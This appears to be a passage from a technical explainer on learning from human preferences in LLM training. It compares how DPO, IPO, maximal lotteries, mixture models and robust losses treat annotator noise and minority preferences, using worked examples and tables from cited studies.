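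For example, suppose three responses, A1, A2 and B, have equal average scores and equally variable noise. Every pair splits 50:50, however the noise is correlated. If all the noise is independent, B is the best of the three 33% of the time. If the noise on A1 and A2 has a correlation of 0.9 and B's noise is independent, B is the best 45% of the time. Lists therefore contain information about which responses are substitutes, and a developer who collects only pairs misses it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give an efficient way to estimate the model, but it requires choices among the same responses in many combinations, which alignment datasets rarely contain.

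Mixed logit models average the softmax over people who score the options differently. With suitable groups of people, they could reproduce the sea salt choices exactly, but not every mixed logit can. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies a mixed logit to DPO, but it varies only how strongly people hold a preference and trains only on pairs. It can represent differences in how decisive annotators are, but not substitution between responses in a list.

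### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the usual training rule with a maximal lottery, a voting rule that selects a probability distribution over responses. For each pair of responses, the margin is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A distribution is a maximal lottery if its average margin against every other distribution is at least zero. A maximal lottery is the equilibrium that Nash learning approximates without the KL penalty, provided that indifferent people choose at random.

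In the colour example, the maximal lottery always selects blue, with or without green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Standard RLHF produced blue when red and blue were the only options, but almost always produced red when green was included. A self-play method that approximates the maximal lottery produced blue both times. Liu and colleagues explain that standard RLHF and Nash learning agree when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. When they don't, only Nash learning is guaranteed to select a response that beats every other by a majority, if one exists.

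Maximal lotteries also handle exact copies well. If C has a copy in the 70% cycle, A and B each keep a third of the probability, and C and its copy share the rest. But a new response can still change the odds between the others. With only A and B available, the lottery always selects A, and adding C to complete the cycle reduces A's probability to a third, the same as B's. Like Nash learning, the rule can give no weight to a large minority's preference. In the sea salt example, it never selects the technical answer, which 40% of people want.

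## Separating noise from lasting disagreement

When 60% of annotators want a plain answer about sea salt and 40% want a technical one, a standard loss treats the minority's votes as errors in measuring one shared opinion. It also assumes that these errors are independent and equally large for every prompt and annotator. If those assumptions hold, collecting more votes averages the errors out. But if the 40% would vote the same way when asked again, more votes only measure the split more precisely, and somebody has to decide which answer users should get.

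### What preference datasets show

Independent errors cancel out because one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that errors were not independent in two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the annotators scored 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

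Symmetric errors around a shared opinion would have left the two averages about equal. But the scale's upper limit may explain part of the gap, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and errors on a very harmful prompt can only lower its score. Removing inconsistent annotators might therefore remove careless ratings or the ratings of people who sincerely see less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether this filtering improves reward models.

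The size of the errors also varies between annotators. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, annotators scored closely matching exchanges at least 15 points apart in 20% of cases overall, but the median annotator did so in 56%, so a few steady annotators must have supplied most of the matching exchanges. One annotator saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in annotators' consistency, so developers can't easily screen for consistent annotators in advance.

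In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether disagreement is mostly error. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different responses, with at least one preference more than slight, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

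| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences. The table makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. For example, an annotator may choose on a whim even when two answers differ in length. Nobody judged the pairs a second time, so the data don't show whether the same people would have disagreed again.

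Reward models trained in the usual way score two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagree about them as when they agree. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict combined ratings on a five-point scale gave responses scores 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Zhang and colleagues' model, which predicts a distribution of scores for each response, was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

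*Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the sources of annotator disagreement. It separates systematic from random variation because only the systematic part contains a pattern that a model can learn. Most datasets don't contain enough information to separate the two.

### Labels without noise

Machine labels have the opposite problem of too little noise. A reward model never ranks a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one, and an LLM judge at temperature zero, where it always picks its most probable output, nearly always gives the same label when a comparison is repeated.

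Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.45 and B at 0.60, as in the first sea salt example. The gap of 0.85 corresponds to a prediction that 70% of annotators prefer A. A developer who uses the model to label pairs records "A over B" every time, so the labels omit the 30% predicted to prefer B.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains how overfitting arises when response A beats response B in every comparison. The best-fitting score gap is then infinite, and the best policy never produces B. The KL penalty therefore has no effect, whatever the value of its weight β.

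Small numbers of human votes cause the same problem. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent votes will be unanimous for A 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less than DPO because reward models underfit in practice. The reward models' scores stay finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

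Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the policy's average win probability instead of its log-odds, minus the same kind of penalty. A win probability can't exceed 100%, so the penalty always matters. If d is again the preferred response's lead in implied score, the loss for one pair is

Loss = (d − ½)²

If a share p of the votes favours A, the loss is lowest when A's lead over B is p − ½. Training therefore widens the lead to at most one half, which it reaches when every vote favours A. The table shows the resulting leads and, for β = 0.1, the factor by which the trained policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B.

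| Votes for A | DPO gap | DPO multiplier | IPO gap | IPO multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 million | 0.3 | 20 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 0.5 | 148 |

The two methods measure reward on different scales, so a developer would not normally use the same β for both. The important difference is in the last row, where only IPO stays finite. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, because it works with average win rates (the Borda count). But it can't recover information missing from the label, so a near-tie and a glaring error have the same target if the judge's verdict is the same.

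IPO's practical benefit over DPO seems small when developers tune both methods well. In *MallowsPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs labeled by a reward model. IPO won 43.4% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO won 42.6%, with standard errors of about 0.8 points. Stopping training early probably gives DPO much of the same protection.

Developers who have the reward model's scores can also avoid the problem by training on a soft label of 70% for A instead of a win, which stops the gap at 0.85. The soft label keeps the disagreement predicted by the reward model in the data, although the prediction is only as good as that model.

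### Asking the same person twice

With human annotators, repeating a question can separate noise from lasting disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe the opinions on a pair with three numbers. Count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0, and let m be the average answer one annotator would give over many repeats. Then:

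- μ is the average of m across annotators, which measures the overall lean towards A.
- τ is the variance of m across annotators, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that express no preference.

If everyone has the same tendencies, τ is 0. If half the annotators always choose A and half always choose B, τ is 1.

Suppose the interface forces a choice and people with no preference pick at random. Two different annotators then disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Two answers from one annotator disagree with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, because both depend on the same m. Subtracting the second from the first gives

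Disagreement between annotators − disagreement of one annotator with themselves = τ/2

For example, suppose two annotators disagree 37% of the time, while one annotator asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time. The difference is 0.17, and τ is twice that, or 0.34. The total variance of a vote, 1 − μ², is twice 0.37, or 0.74. Lasting differences between people therefore account for 46% of the variance, and the rest is inconsistency within each person.

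Different patterns of disagreement can produce the same value of τ. If these figures describe a single pair, they fit a population in which 83% of annotators choose A 89% of the time and the other 17% choose B 89% of the time. They fit equally well if 59% of annotators always choose A and the rest are nearly undecided, choosing B 59% of the time. Only the first population has a minority that firmly prefers B. Asking each annotator a third time would distinguish the two populations.

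Anonymous forced choices can't reveal any of this, because they depend only on μ. In each of the populations below, A gets half the votes.

| Population | Anonymous votes for A | Changes answer when asked again | Says "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone states a preference, but at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

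Repeats identify only the second population, and letting annotators abstain identifies only the third, so a developer needs both to estimate all three numbers. Saravanan and colleagues propose asking for more information when α is high, personalizing responses when τ is high, and averaging the votes when both are low. They tested this rule only on synthetic data that matched their model.

A developer can estimate the average τ across a dataset without collecting many votes on every pair, because the formula also holds for averages over pairs. In this example, 400 repeated judgments and 400 judgments by two different people would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06. That is enough to assess the dataset as a whole, but not to identify which prompts are contested.

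Both disagreement rates must come from the same annotators and the same kind of pairs. In the study mentioned earlier, ten people repeated comparisons after three days and changed their answers 32% of the time, while InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other 27.4% of the time. Combining these figures would give a negative τ, which is impossible. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely judges the same item twice in widely used preference datasets, and suggest adding a small set of repeats.

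The method assumes that, given an annotator's lasting tendencies, their second answer is independent of their first. If annotators remember and repeat their first answer, noise will look like lasting disagreement. The same happens if an annotator always picks the response on the left and the two responses keep their positions, so the repeat should swap them. An identical repeat is useless for LLM judges at temperature zero, because each judge always gives the same answer and the formula would count every difference between two judges as lasting.

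Lasting disagreement can also come from mistaken beliefs or different readings of the criterion, rather than from values. Someone who believes that sea salt comes from fish will vote for C every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who read "helpful" as "informative", "emotionally supportive" or "actionable". Each annotator can be consistent while answering a different question. A developer can check for this by asking annotators how they understood the criterion, and can fix it with clearer instructions.

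### Hidden groups in choices among three

Repeating a question requires going back to the same annotators. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that lists of three responses can reveal hidden groups of annotators even if each annotator answers only once.

Suppose half the annotators in one population choose among A, B and C with weights of 9, 3 and 1, and the other half with weights of 1, 3 and 9. In a second population, used for comparison, everyone is indifferent among the three.

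| Choice | Two opposed groups | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% |
| B over C | 50% | 50% |
| A over C | 50% | 50% |
| A best of three | 38.5% | 33.3% |
| B best of three | 23.1% | 33.3% |
| C best of three | 38.5% | 33.3% |

The two groups' preferences cancel out in every pair, so no number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can distinguish the populations. B wins less often in the list of three because both groups rank it in the middle.

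The odds of A over B are even in pairs but 5 to 3 in the list, so the hidden groups violate IIA. Near-duplicates can also violate it, which means that the developer needs further assumptions to conclude that groups are the cause. Chidambaram and colleagues take theirs from a theorem that Jeremy Fox and other economists published in 2012. It requires the following:

- Each annotator chooses from at least three responses according to the softmax.
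- Each response's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and simplicity, and only the weights differ between annotators.
- Very large weights are rare enough that the averages of their powers determine the distribution.
- The features vary freely from list to list, over a range that includes zero.
- An annotator's weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.

Under these conditions, one favourite from each of a very large number of annotators determines the whole distribution of weights. The last condition is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts at random. It probably fails when users write their own prompts, since someone who asks about ion exchange is more likely to want a technical answer.

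Pairs can also work if the developer records who made each judgment. The developer can then recover an annotator's weights from their win probabilities on enough varied pairs, at least one for each feature. But a realistic reward model has so many features that nobody could judge enough pairs.

Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO to find the groups. It starts with several copies of the language model, one for each assumed group. It estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each group from how well each copy predicts their choices. It then trains each copy with DPO, giving more weight to choices from annotators who are more likely to belong to that copy's group, and repeats both steps. A second algorithm combines the copies into one policy that minimizes the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses compared with having its own policy.

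In one experiment, simulated users, each with one of three personalities, chose phrases that suited them. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first, and each user made one choice. The table shows how often the best trained model for each personality correctly predicted that personality's preferences.

| Training | First personality (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
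|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with the groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Best-of-three choices improved accuracy for the opposed groups, as expected from the theory, but it remained far below what is possible when the groups are known. Part of the gain may come simply from having a third option, since a best-of-three choice carries more information than a pairwise choice even when there are no groups.

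A second experiment used opinion-survey data to simulate users from four countries. Each user made 32 pairwise choices, so the algorithm could use the connections between a user's choices. EM-DPO predicted preferences about as well as a single DPO model, with average accuracies of 73.5% and 73.0%. But the combined policy was fairer, with a largest regret of 1.73 compared with 3.18 for the single model.

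### When three responses are not enough

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, in which each group has its own scores. It adapts an earlier theorem that such a mixture is not identifiable if the number of ranked responses is less than twice the number of groups. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four responses, which seems to contradict the result for three.

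Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem uses known features to connect the lists, so a preference for simplicity that appears in one list helps to interpret the next. The mixture theorem, by contrast, lets every response have an unrelated score in each group. It also proves only that some different mixtures give identical rankings.

In an example from Li and colleagues, half the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. If each annotator ranks only three of the four, the results are the same as for a population split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of three show that people disagree over A and B and over C and D, but only rankings of all four show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

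The MoPLEx method lengthens the rankings without more work from annotators. A language model generates extra responses, and the method places them, unordered, below the ones that annotators ranked. An algorithm like EM-DPO then fits the groups. MoPLEx calculates exact scores for only a few responses per list and estimates the rest from those, which cuts running time and memory by up to two thirds.

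The generated responses that MoPLEx adds contain no new information about what people want, because nobody judged them. Li and colleagues prove that longer lists make the groups identifiable, but their theorem applies to data in which any response in the list can be ranked first, whereas MoPLEx always puts the generated responses at the bottom. A model trained on the rankings gave the same placement for about 81% of them.

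Even so, the method worked well in the paper's tests. On UltraFeedback it assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right group, compared with about 27% for mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, which is close to the 25% expected by chance. It correctly predicted the order of 75.0% of pairs. This fell to 70.7% without the extra responses and to 65.5% with a single group, so most of the benefit came from allowing several groups.

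The four "groups" in that test were GPT-4's rankings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and the researchers kept only prompts on which these rankings differed. A second test used 12 simulated personas. Neither test shows how well the method would find groups of real people, whose opinions overlap more. Li and colleagues also warn that the method could learn spurious links between preferences and demographic groups.

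### What each remedy does to a minority

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B. The table shows how much each method multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B, assuming β = 0.1, many votes and training to convergence.

| Method | Assumption about disagreement | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Equal noise around one opinion | 4,800 |
| Label smoothing, 10% | Any label may be wrong | 760 |
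| Flip correction, 10% | A known share of labels is reversed | 59,000 |
| Robust loss, 5% | Any recorded ranking may be wrong | 950 |
| MallowsPO, on a prompt rated as contested | Noise varies by prompt, and the language model's uncertainty reveals it | 23 million |
| Mixture of two groups | Each group has its own scores | One policy per group |

Label smoothing replaces each win with a soft label, here 90% for the recorded winner and 10% for the loser. This prevents infinite gaps, because even unanimous votes produce a gap of only 2.2. It also narrows the majority's lead, but at this value of β the minority would still almost never see its preferred answer.

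Flip correction estimates what the votes would have been without errors. It can erase real disagreement if the developer takes the error rate from disagreement between annotators. For example, if 70% of votes favor A and the developer sets the error rate to 30%, the corrected share for A is 100%. Asking each annotator the same question twice gives a better estimate of the error rate. An annotator who changes their answer 20% of the time is making errors in about 11% of votes, if errors are equally likely in both directions.

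Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend this kind of protection to whole rankings. Their loss is

Loss = (1 − ρ) × (Plackett-Luce loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ × (Plackett-Luce loss on the worst possible ranking)

The worst ranking is the reverse of the model's current order, so it can be found by sorting the scores. For pairs, this amounts to smoothing only the labels the model already agrees with. A narrow majority then becomes a tie, so with ρ at 5%, a response that wins 52% of votes gets the same score as its rival.

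Wu and colleagues trained models on deliberately corrupted UltraFeedback rankings, then measured the models' rank correlation with clean rankings. When a lower response was moved to first place in every training list, the robust loss raised the correlation for an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.103 to 0.146. With 40% of lists corrupted, the gain was only 0.008, and with clean data the robust loss did slightly worse (0.347 against 0.362). Raising ρ to 10% removed most of the benefits. The experiment assumes a correct ranking exists. If the unusual rankings came from people with different tastes, the same loss would treat their views as corruption.

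MallowsPO drops the assumption of equal noise across prompts. It multiplies the score gap in the DPO loss by a factor that is smaller for prompts with high dispersion, where people are expected to disagree more. "What is the capital of Kentucky?" gets a larger factor than "How do you get over a fear?" The smaller factor also slows the first training steps on contested prompts, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

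With many votes and long training, however, the effect reverses. The loss is lowest when c times the gap equals the log-odds of the votes, so setting c to 0.5 doubles the gap. This doubling is correct if the votes are noisy measurements of one opinion, because noise makes the true gap look smaller, but it exaggerates the majority's lead if the 30% sincerely prefer B.

Chen and colleagues estimate dispersion from the language model's uncertainty about the next word rather than from human disagreement. Their method, MallowsPO, would therefore treat a divisive political question as settled if the model answered it in a confident, predictable style. In their tests, MallowsPO beat DPO in 51–58% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogue data, but for Llama 3 8B the advantage on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 was only about half a point. They say they have yet to explain why the method helps.

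Mixture models are the only remedy in the table that can keep the minority's preference separate, but they can still lose it. If the developer allows too few groups, a small one merges into a larger one. If the data are anonymous pairs, the fitted groups may be arbitrary. The preference can also be lost in the last step, when the developer either gives users different policies or combines the groups' preferences. Minimizing the largest regret protects a group regardless of its size, including one made up of careless annotators, so it is worth first repeating some comparisons to check that each member of the group answers consistently.
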